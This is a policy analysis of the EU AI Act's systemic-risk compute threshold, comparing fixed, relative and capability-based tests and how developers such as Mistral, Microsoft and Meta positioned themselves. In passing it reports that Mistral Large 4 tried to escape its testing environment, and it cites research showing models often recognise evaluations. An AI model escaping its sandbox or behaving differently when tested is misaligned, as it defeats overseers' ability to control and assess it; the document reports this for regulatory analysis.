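The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which supports a threshold that rises with the frontier. When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, the largest known training run, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had used about five times the threshold. By mid-2025 the largest known run was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 floating-point operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would have restored roughly the same ratio.

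Article 51(3) also says that amendments should make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". It names two developments that can make amendments necessary, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper and lets developers train larger models, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

Anyone who wants the threshold to catch a fixed level of danger should therefore oppose a rise. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would be equivalent to 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. The new threshold would then allow about 90 times as much effective compute as the original did before the presumption applied. The multiple is about 30 at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range and about 280 at the fast end. GPT-4 is less alarming now than in 2023 because people have used it for years without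 the worst harms, but that experience provides little evidence about models trained with dozens of times more effective compute.

This argument has led to little organised opposition to 10^26. The clearest expert case against a higher threshold is Hacker's call for 10^24 in December 2023, which predates the request. By Kumar and Manning's historical count, a 10^24 threshold would have covered 19 models at the end of 2023, compared with 4 above 10^25, and it would cover far more today.

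Pinsent Masons gave arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold without choosing between them. Raising it would fit the EU's drive to simplify its digital rules, while lowering it would reflect how much developers can do with less compute, as DeepSeek had shown. Lowering it would also add to the workload, because a threshold low enough to catch DeepSeek-V3 would bring in many less capable models.

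Civil society groups have mostly defended the Act as a whole. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), which the digital rights network sent on 9 July with 51 other experts, academics and organisations, opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the Act and criticised a wider trend of deregulation. Raising the threshold by delegated act would not reopen the Act, which already includes the power to change the number. Groups that see a higher threshold as part of the same trend may well object to it, but no civil society statement specifically against 10^26 has surfaced.

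Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

If the threshold is meant to follow the frontier, the law could define it as a fraction of the largest training run instead of a fixed number. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator updates the threshold every three months to cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one.

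They project that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals ranging from 6 to 35 over the period. The number stays stable because the threshold rises with the largest training run, and that stability would make it much easier for the AI Office to plan its work. If the rule covered only models trained with at least about a third of the largest run's compute, the median would be 6 to 8 a year.

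A relative threshold would sometimes have been stricter than the EU's. In July 2024 the largest known run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. That would have covered the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, at about 6.3 × 10^24, which the fixed threshold leaves out. DeepSeek-V3 would have been in scope only under the widest version that Kumar and Manning consider, which covers models with at least about a thirtieth of the largest run's compute.

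The release of Grok-3 then raised a tenth of the largest run to 4.6 × 10^25, so a threshold set at that fraction would have risen ninefold for everyone because of one company's model. A developer with a large enough budget could do this deliberately, training one very large model to take its own smaller models out of scope. A regulator could reduce the problem by basing the threshold on the average of the five or ten largest runs.

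Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run could also reveal confidential information. The Commission could calculate this threshold more accurately than outsiders can, because it receives compute estimates from every provider that notifies it. But once it was published, anyone could multiply it by ten and learn how much compute the leading developer had used. Microsoft described such figures as potentially highly sensitive. Publishing an average, or rounding to the nearest half power of ten, would reveal less.

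Developers would also lose some certainty under a relative threshold. They can plan years ahead around the fixed threshold of 10^25, but a relative one would stay the same for only three months, and a training run may take longer than that. The threshold would mostly rise, so a developer that prepared for the systemic-risk duties might find at release that they no longer applied to its model. That is a smaller problem than finding at release that the duties unexpectedly did apply.

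## Could capability tests replace the compute threshold?

Raising the threshold or tying it to the largest training run would still classify models by the computation that went into them. Google, Microsoft and the German digital association Bitkom have all argued for looking more directly at what models can do. But a "capability-based" approach can mean four quite different rules:

- Tests replace compute. The FLOP threshold disappears and test results decide a model's status. Google preferred this in 2023 if there had to be an extra tier at all, and Bitkom sees it as a long-term possibility.
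- Tests are an option. The provider chooses whether compute or test results determine its model's status, as Microsoft proposed in June 2025.
- Compute comes first, with a way out. A model above the threshold is in the class, but its provider can use test results to argue that it should not be. This is roughly how the Act works now.
- Tests add models below the threshold. Compute still counts, but a model that needed little of it can enter the class because it performs well. The Act also allows this, one model at a time.

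### Rebuttal under the current rules

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks providers seeking to rebut the presumption of systemic risk for their model's benchmark results, or forecasts of them. It also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, the tools it is expected to use and the length of text it can process. Their arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

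In theory, a provider could also admit that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has almost ruled out this argument, because it does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. Google wanted tests to give developers credit for added safety features. Under the guidelines, those features count towards the duty to reduce risks but don't change the model's classification.

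Timing is a bigger obstacle, because a developer planning to cross the threshold has to notify before it has a model to test. It can only forecast benchmark scores, for example from smaller models trained in the same way. Article 52 refers to arguments a provider presents "with its notification", and the Commission does not explain whether the provider can submit real scores after training.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The guidelines set no deadline for a decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or it learns that the decision rested on wrong information, and the Commission can then reverse the decision.

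The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter* asked for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption in a statement that the European Commission published with the chapter in July 2025. They also asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on capabilities. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Because they were independent experts, support for a better way to contest the presumption doesn't come only from companies that would benefit from it.

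### Designation below the threshold

The Commission has to justify classifying a model under 10^25 FLOP as systemic-risk, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. Under evaluations, the Commission can consider how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. No score or combination of scores automatically qualifies a model as systemic-risk.

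The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. The provider must wait at least six months to request a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. These waiting periods limit the work the Commission has to do to defend its decisions, but a mistaken designation could last for much of a model's commercial life.

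The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells providers to send notifications and reassessment requests through a secure platform called EU SEND. It doesn't report any rebuttal or designation so far, but this is only weak evidence that there have been none, because the page is a practical guide to compliance and the platform is confidential.

### Microsoft's optional alternative

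Microsoft's submission to the German economics ministry, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, proposed a capabilities-based approach as "an optional alternative to compute thresholds". Microsoft wanted providers that were happy with the FLOP count to be able to keep using it, because it had doubts about relying on benchmarks alone.

The submission leaves out most of what such a rule would need. Microsoft did not propose a passing score, explain who would run the tests, or say whether a provider could switch from one measure to the other. It did suggest six categories of ability for the benchmarks to cover:

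- general reasoning, meaning understanding language and showing knowledge across many subjects
- expert-level scientific and mathematical reasoning
- understanding of video, images and the spatial relationships between objects
- reasoning over long inputs
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering across whole code repositories.

Microsoft wanted to use categories so that no single benchmark would count too much. All six measure general ability, which fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but none directly measures a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon.

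Microsoft also made a good argument that the threshold can discourage safety training. If a model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, further training to make it safer could take it over the threshold. The Commission's one-third rule later removed most of this problem for other companies that modify the model, but the original developer still has it because its own fine-tuning counts towards the total.

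### Models derived from a model already assessed

Microsoft's most detailed request concerned modified models. The third draft of the Code of Practice, published on 11 March 2025 according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had introduced the idea of a "safely derived model". A signatory would not have to repeat the safety and security measures for such a model. In Microsoft's account, the draft set three conditions, all of which had to hold:

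1. The original systemic-risk model has gone through the Code's full risk process, is already on the market and has no unresolved safety or security flaws. The company also needs to understand the original well enough, which the draft assumes for its own models and open-source ones.
2. The new model comes directly from the original, for example by fine-tuning, distillation or storing the parameters with less precision.
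3. The company can reasonably assume that the new model is no riskier. Qualified testers must find that it scores no higher on any leading benchmark of general ability, within a negligible margin of error. The changes must not be intended or likely to make it more capable or weaken its safeguards, and the company must not foresee any new way for it to cause systemic harm.

In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models. Microsoft thought the benchmark condition was too strict and wanted a modified model to qualify if it performed no better than the original in a majority of the relevant categories.

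Random variation gives Microsoft a point. Suppose a modification changes nothing that matters, but each of the six categories has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. If these errors are independent, the chance that none of the categories shows one is

0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

About a quarter of harmless modifications would therefore fail a rule that requires a modification to pass in every category. Under a majority rule, a modification would fail only if at least three of the six categories showed false improvements, which would happen about 0.2% of the time.

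But the majority rule would also let through a model with large real gains in two categories, such as autonomy and software engineering. Microsoft did not suggest a limit on those gains, although the draft's ban on changes meant to increase general capabilities would still have applied. A rule that allowed small increases in any category but no large ones would account for random variation without creating this gap.

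Microsoft also cited the derived-model rule as a precedent for classifying models by capability. The precedent is limited because the rule starts from a model that has already gone through a full risk assessment. Matching that model's scores is useful evidence about a close copy, but a model trained from scratch may have no assessed original to compare it with.

The final Code has a related rule for "similarly safe" models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can skip independent external evaluation if they show that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code, judged by benchmark performance and how alike the models are. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports for such models. In both texts, the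 model still counts as a systemic-risk model, and the rule only reduces its provider's work.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) address the related question of when a modified model becomes a new one. They propose judging this by changes in the model's behaviour, whereas the Commission's guidelines go by the amount of compute used to modify it.

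### Bitkom's longer timetable

Bitkom represents more than 2,200 companies, including almost all the large international ones. Its June 2025 position paper, *AI Act Simplification*, proposes regular reviews now and possibly a different measure later. The Commission would reassess the systemic-risk threshold every six months and the lower threshold for general-purpose models at least once a year. Bitkom proposed no figure for either threshold, whereas Microsoft asked for 10^26.

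In the long term, Bitkom wants capability tests to complement or replace the compute threshold, once testing methods mature and there are reliable benchmarks that models don't max out as quickly. Its examples of capabilities to test are offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy and the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Bitkom's tests would pick out different models from Microsoft's. A mid-ranking model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities would get an unremarkable average across Microsoft's six categories but still raise concern in Bitkom's cyber test. Bitkom's approach is better suited to catching models that reach a fixed level of danger, but it fits less well with the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones.

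Bitkom's paper and Microsoft's submission contain almost identically worded requests for a grace period for the Code of Practice, so they are not independent evidence of what the industry wants. The documents don't show which text came first, or whether both drew on a third.

### A benchmark score instead of a FLOP count

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, has published the most developed plan for a capability threshold. Between September 2024 and June 2025, 15 outside experts worked with the centre and the AI Office to produce six studies. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* that the studies could shape enforcement. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

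Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would run every candidate model on the same set of benchmarks and combine the results into one score. If the score is at least as high as that of a reference model chosen by the regulator, the model has high-impact capabilities. The set they suggest has six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
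- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
- MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, short programming problems
- a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software projects
- a subset of MLE-bench, which consists of machine learning engineering tasks.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method with the first four benchmarks on 33 models. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This gave

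S = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30A + 1.98H − 5.25

where S is the combined score and M, G, A and H are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had results of 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884, which come to about 1.81 with these rounded weights and 1.83 in the study. The four benchmarks have almost equal influence, so a simple average would rank the models similarly. The combined score captures 69% of the variation between the models' results.

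Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustrative reference model. The table combines four of their scores with the compute figures already given and shows which models each rule would classify as systemic-risk.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-2.5 72B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
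| Benchmark score | 1.83 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Compute alone | Out | Out | In | In |
| Tests replace compute | In | In | In | Out |
| Provider chooses the measure | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Compute first, with a way out | Out | Out | In | Out, if the Commission agrees |
| Tests add models below the threshold | In | In | In | In |

Letting providers choose between compute and tests would cover the fewest models, because each would pick the measure that left its model out. DeepSeek would pick compute and Meta would pick tests. A rebuttal could also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta would have to persuade the Commission, and the duties would apply until it did.

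The table also depends heavily on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do if it is OpenAI's o1-preview. According to the study, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o by July 2025. Choosing a reference model is a policy decision, much like choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, and developers would lobby over it too.

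### Errors near the threshold

DeepSeek-R1 came third from last among the 33 models, even though it matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics in DeepSeek's own tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before it answered. They call their data a proof of concept and warn that there may be other such cases. One likely example is Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that scored 73% on MATH-level-5, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

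Under the tiered procedure suggested to save money, a model that scores below an illustrative 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. R1's erroneous score was 50%, so a regulator relying on it would have cleared one of the most capable models of early 2025 at the first step.

The ranking is fairly robust, since leaving out any one of the four benchmarks reverses the order of about 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models. But small errors matter most for models that score close to a legal threshold. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large scored 0.94, only 0.05 below GPT-4o. An extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap, and the smallest random errors that Hobbhahn and colleagues used to test their method had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Closer examination of models within a margin around the threshold could help, though this would give up some of the simplicity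 of a single score.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the problem set to correct errors (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A legal threshold based on the benchmark would still have lasted about 14 months at most. Training compute has no maximum score, so a FLOP threshold can't saturate in this way.

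Hobbhahn and colleagues expected the benchmarks to saturate and recommended updating them, the reference model and the instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the top three models were within one percentage point of the maximum. This rule works poorly for small benchmarks. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, each worth 2.3 percentage points, so the rule would apply only once three models had perfect scores. The regulator could avoid this by setting a lower effective maximum, which the study allows.

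Updates every six months would also be hard to fit into the Act, because the Commission is supposed to specify the testing tools by delegated act and is already late with its criteria for systemic risk.

Regular updates don't help much if the benchmark has faults that nobody has noticed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which models had often failed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests make models look weaker and prior exposure makes them look stronger, so a regulator couldn't correct the scores with a simple adjustment.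 Hobbhahn and colleagues had included a 50-problem sample of this benchmark in their proposal a few months earlier.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models can therefore often recognise a test, though this result doesn't show that they deliberately do worse on it. It is still a reason to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one, since a model can't easily solve problems beyond its ability.

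### Who would run the tests, and when

Running the benchmarks would not be expensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding or shortening any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They assume providers might test their own models, following standard instructions for the prompts, settings and number of runs. For tests where a model acts as an agent, the provider also has to give it software tools, which makes it easier for the provider to hold back the model's performance.

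They expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers would take a low score to mean a poor model. That protection is weak if a provider can use extra effort to get a score it publishes for customers and give the regulator a different one. As a stronger safeguard, they suggest that the regulator's results should count if they are substantially better than the provider's using the same method. They would also ban providers from training a model on the test questions, whether to raise or lower its score.

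A regulator could use secret questions to detect that kind of training, but providers need the questions to test their own models in full. The proposal therefore starts with public benchmarks and lets the regulator add secret ones. The secret questions would let the AI Office check the scores but would also mean more work for its staff.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it, but it is unclear whether it has enough staff to do this regularly. In 2025 the drafters of the Code's safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for better pay to attract technical experts. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news article, also described the Commission as under-resourced.

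Costlier safety tests would add to the workload. In another Joint Research Centre study, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend using them only for models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk areas. They also call for incentives to develop standardised safety benchmarks, so the tests of dangerous abilities that Bitkom wants are not yet ready to be a legal trigger.

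Even good capability tests would come too late to replace the compute threshold completely, because the duty to manage risks begins with the main pre-training run, before there is a model to test. If test results alone decided a model's status, developers would have to predict those results, or the duties would have to start later.

Microsoft's proposal would give firms the most room to choose favourable tests, because it doesn't specify who decides which categories are "relevant". The Joint Research Centre's method would give them much less, since the regulator would choose the benchmarks, the reference model and the instructions.

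## How did developers near the threshold position themselves?

Raising the threshold, changing how compute is counted and adding capability tests would each help some developers more than others. A higher threshold would help companies with models just above 10^25 FLOP the most and those with models far above it the least. The table lists each developer's largest model that has a compute estimate, along with the developer's views and its decision on the Code of Practice. The estimates come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, except DeepSeek's, which is based on the parameter and token counts that DeepSeek published. The signatures come from the running list on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

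| Developer | Largest model with an estimate (FLOP) | View of compute as the measure | View of the number | Date of view | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Act too focused on technology | Wants thresholds "defined", gives no figure | March 2025; December 2025 or later | Signed in full |
| Aleph Alpha | None on the list | Not established | Not established | – | Signed in full |
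| Cohere | None on the list | Company view not established; its research head opposed fixed thresholds | Not established | July 2024 | Signed in full |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10^24 | Not established | Not established | – | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | Not established | Not established | – | Not signed |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | Not established | Not established | – | Not signed |
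| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | Not established | Not established | – | Refused, July 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Prefers performance tests | Opposed any compute threshold | October 2023 | Signed in full |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Open to capability or compute | Not established | May 2023 | Signed in full |
| Microsoft | None on the list | Tests best in principle, compute for now | 10^26 | June 2025 | Signed in full |
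| Amazon | None on the list | Not established | Not established | – | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Not established | Co-founder expected 10^25 to catch far more companies than intended | March 2024 | Signed in full |
| xAI | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Not established | Not established | – | Safety and Security chapter only |

A developer whose view is "not established" may still have stated one, for example in its reply to the Commission's 2025 consultation. Several of these companies have released newer models since mid-2025, and the list has no estimates for those. Microsoft is the only company here with a documented request for a particular figure, and Epoch AI found no Microsoft model above 10^25.

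### Mistral's change of tone

Mistral is the only European developer on Epoch's list. In 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposed any regulation of the model itself. By March 2025 he sounded more relaxed. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but that regulation was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. He was more concerned about market fragmentation and how ambitious European companies were in adopting AI. Mensch was talking about the Act as a whole, but his complaint about technology could also apply to a compute threshold, which depends on how a developer built a model rather than what people use it for.

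The French government had gone further six weeks earlier. According to MLex, in a document dated 20 January 2025 it asked the Commission to review the threshold urgently and update it before the duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August. Mistral was the obvious French beneficiary, but the request is evidence only of what the government wanted.

Mistral was then among the first companies to sign the Code, on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's page now lists 21 companies that signed in full, plus xAI, with no explanation of why the count differs from Euronews'.

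Mistral's full signature includes the Safety and Security chapter, but it doesn't show whether Mistral thinks any of its models pose systemic risk, because a company without such a model can sign the chapter with little added burden. Of the 21 full signatories, only Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had a model on Epoch's list.

Mistral set out its policy requests in more detail in *European AI: A playbook to own it*, which is undated but cites EU statistics from December 2025. To simplify digital regulation, it asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose AI. The request is odd because Article 51 already contains a threshold. Mistral may want the Commission to explain more precisely when it will designate a model below 10^25 or accept a rebuttal above it. It may also want different thresholds, though unlike Microsoft it did not ask for 10^26.

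Mistral's other requests in the same list are about timing and burden. It wants standards and guidelines to be ready before new rules apply, and it wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It says simplification should not sacrifice the aims of the rules.

Mistral also proposes its own size threshold in the playbook. AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million would have to submit independently checked environmental assessments before competing for public contracts. Mistral therefore accepts in principle that the largest companies can have extra duties, at least when size is measured by revenue and the duty is environmental reporting.

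### Is Mistral Large 4 above the threshold?

Mistral's older models probably exceeded the threshold, though not by much. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the first Mistral Large from the known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. For Large 2, it also used benchmark scores and information about the training cluster, and estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Both estimates are imprecise. Epoch's benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an overestimate of that size would mean Large 2 used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

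The design of Large 2 supports the higher figure. The model has 123 billion parameters, all active for every token, so training it on about 13.6 trillion tokens would take 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens to train the Llama model it released in the same month. Because Large 2 came out before August 2025, Mistral has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

The newest model, Large 4, is harder to place. Mistral offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the parameters on 29 October. The preview had 49 billion active parameters, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. In the documentation for the general release, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the figure is 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion. Rearranging the rule of thumb C ≈ 6PD gives the number of tokens needed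 to reach the threshold. For the preview figure this is

D = 10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

or about 34 trillion tokens. The table makes the same calculation for Mistral's recent large models, with the parameter count for Large 3 from Mistral AI.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion |
| Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion |
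| Large 4, preview | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| Large 4, general release | 52 billion | 32 trillion |

Mistral Large 4 has more than eight times as many parameters as Large 2 but needs less than half as much compute per training token, because Mistral switched to a mixture-of-experts design. This moved its flagship further from the threshold for any given amount of training data.

These token counts are inferences from the architecture about how much data Mistral would have needed to exceed the 10^25 threshold in pre-training. Mistral hasn't disclosed how much it used. The total of 34 trillion is more than twice what Meta and DeepSeek each used in 2024, which suggests that pre-training may have stayed below the threshold. But training datasets have grown since then, and Alibaba reportedly trained Qwen3-Max on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

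The hardware doesn't settle the question either. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, The Tribune reported, but the report gives no duration. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation, the cluster performs

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

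and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 24 days. At 25% utilisation it takes seven weeks. Mistral could easily have trained for that long, because about five months had passed since its last major model, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. ("Le Chonk" is the company's nickname for Large 4.)

The Act also counts compute used outside pre-training. If Mistral used 20 trillion tokens with 52 billion active parameters, pre-training would have taken about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would cross the threshold if reinforcement learning and private synthetic data added another 3.8 × 10^24.

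Mistral told the press in October that it expected "large and rapid improvements in the weeks and months to come". If those improvements come from further training of Large 4, the model's total training compute could exceed the threshold after its release.

Mistral has been no more open about compute for earlier models. In December 2025, the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored the company zero on disclosure of Mistral Medium 3's training compute, data size, training time and hardware. Signatories of the Code have to document their models for the AI Office, so the Commission may have figures that the public doesn't.

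*Mistral Large 4*, an article from the Austrian outlet news.at, reports that Mistral's documents do not show how Large 4 is classified under the systemic-risk rules. It also says that the licence lets companies modify the model and use it commercially, but that anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. According to the marketing news site PPC Land's summary of the Commission's guidelines, dual licensing that requires payment for commercial use disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption. Mistral therefore probably has to produce the ordinary documentation whatever the compute total, which determines only whether the systemic-risk duties also apply.

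If Large 4 did cross the threshold, Mistral would have evidence to rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Mistral says it scores highest among Western open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but that Chinese open models score higher. Mistral also says the model is "closing the gap with frontier models", which implies that a gap remains. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model clearly behind them doesn't qualify.

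The cybersecurity results make that argument harder to make. Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching a real software vulnerability, and it accepts that the model could make real attacks easier. It says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. The refusal rate matters less for a model that people can download, because they can train it to stop refusing.

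Mistral took some of the steps that the Safety and Security chapter sets out for systemic-risk providers. According to Cybernews, it arranged for cybersecurity experts and government authorities to test a less restricted version of Large 4 before the public release. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected this and prevented it. It is unclear whether Mistral has written the safety framework that the Code requires of these providers.

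Customer demand may explain the testing better than the Act does. Mistral sells Large 4 for defending against cyberattacks, and banks or governments buying it for that purpose would want outside checks regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Mensch has not become more receptive to the wider case for the rules. After executives of American AI companies warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, he dismissed such arguments as self-serving.

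### Aleph Alpha, Cohere and the Chinese developers

Aleph Alpha in Germany and Cohere in Canada both signed the Code in full, and neither has a model on Epoch AI's list. Their absence doesn't prove that all their models are below the threshold, because Epoch exhaustively reviewed the releases of only seven companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). It looked at other known developers only briefly, or through leaderboards. The list is therefore better evidence that Microsoft has no model above the threshold than that Cohere, Aleph Alpha or Amazon has none.

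In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the clearest criticism of fixed compute thresholds from anyone at these smaller companies. She was writing as a researcher, so the essay is weak evidence of what Cohere's management wanted. Cohere signed the Code about a year later.

A company below the threshold has mixed interests. A higher threshold would let it train larger models without extra duties, but it would also free competitors that already have those duties, and a small developer may prefer that its larger rivals keep them. The threshold matters more to a company as it gets closer to it, and more companies will soon be close if the number of large models rises as projected.

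Of the Chinese developers below the threshold, Alibaba was the closest. By the rule of thumb, the 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP of its Qwen-2.5 72B corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens, and training on another 5 trillion would have put it over the threshold. The Chinese models that Epoch AI placed above it were two versions of Zhipu's GLM-4, ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25 FLOP) and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25 FLOP).

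None of these companies is on the Commission's list of signatories, and neither is DeepSeek. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also names Baidu as a non-signatory. Their absence doesn't show what they think of the threshold, because signing is voluntary and a developer that doesn't offer a model in the EU has no reason to sign.

Chinese open-weight models can also reach European customers through other companies. In August 2026, Mistral began offering other developers' models, starting with GLM 5.3 from the Beijing developer Z.ai, Cybernews reported. When a company builds another developer's model into its own product, the original developer normally remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's account of the guidelines. If a Chinese developer excluded the EU, a European company that integrated its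 model could become responsible for it, and so be affected by the threshold even though it had used no training compute.

### Meta's refusal to sign the Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. PPC Land quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He warned that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on those models. He also pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation.

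Kaplan doesn't mention the threshold in his quoted reasons, although Meta had one of the largest stakes in it. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated 5.2 × 10^25 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. A threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from both models. Because Meta released Llama's parameters publicly, it could also have regained the open-source exemption if its licence met the Act's conditions.

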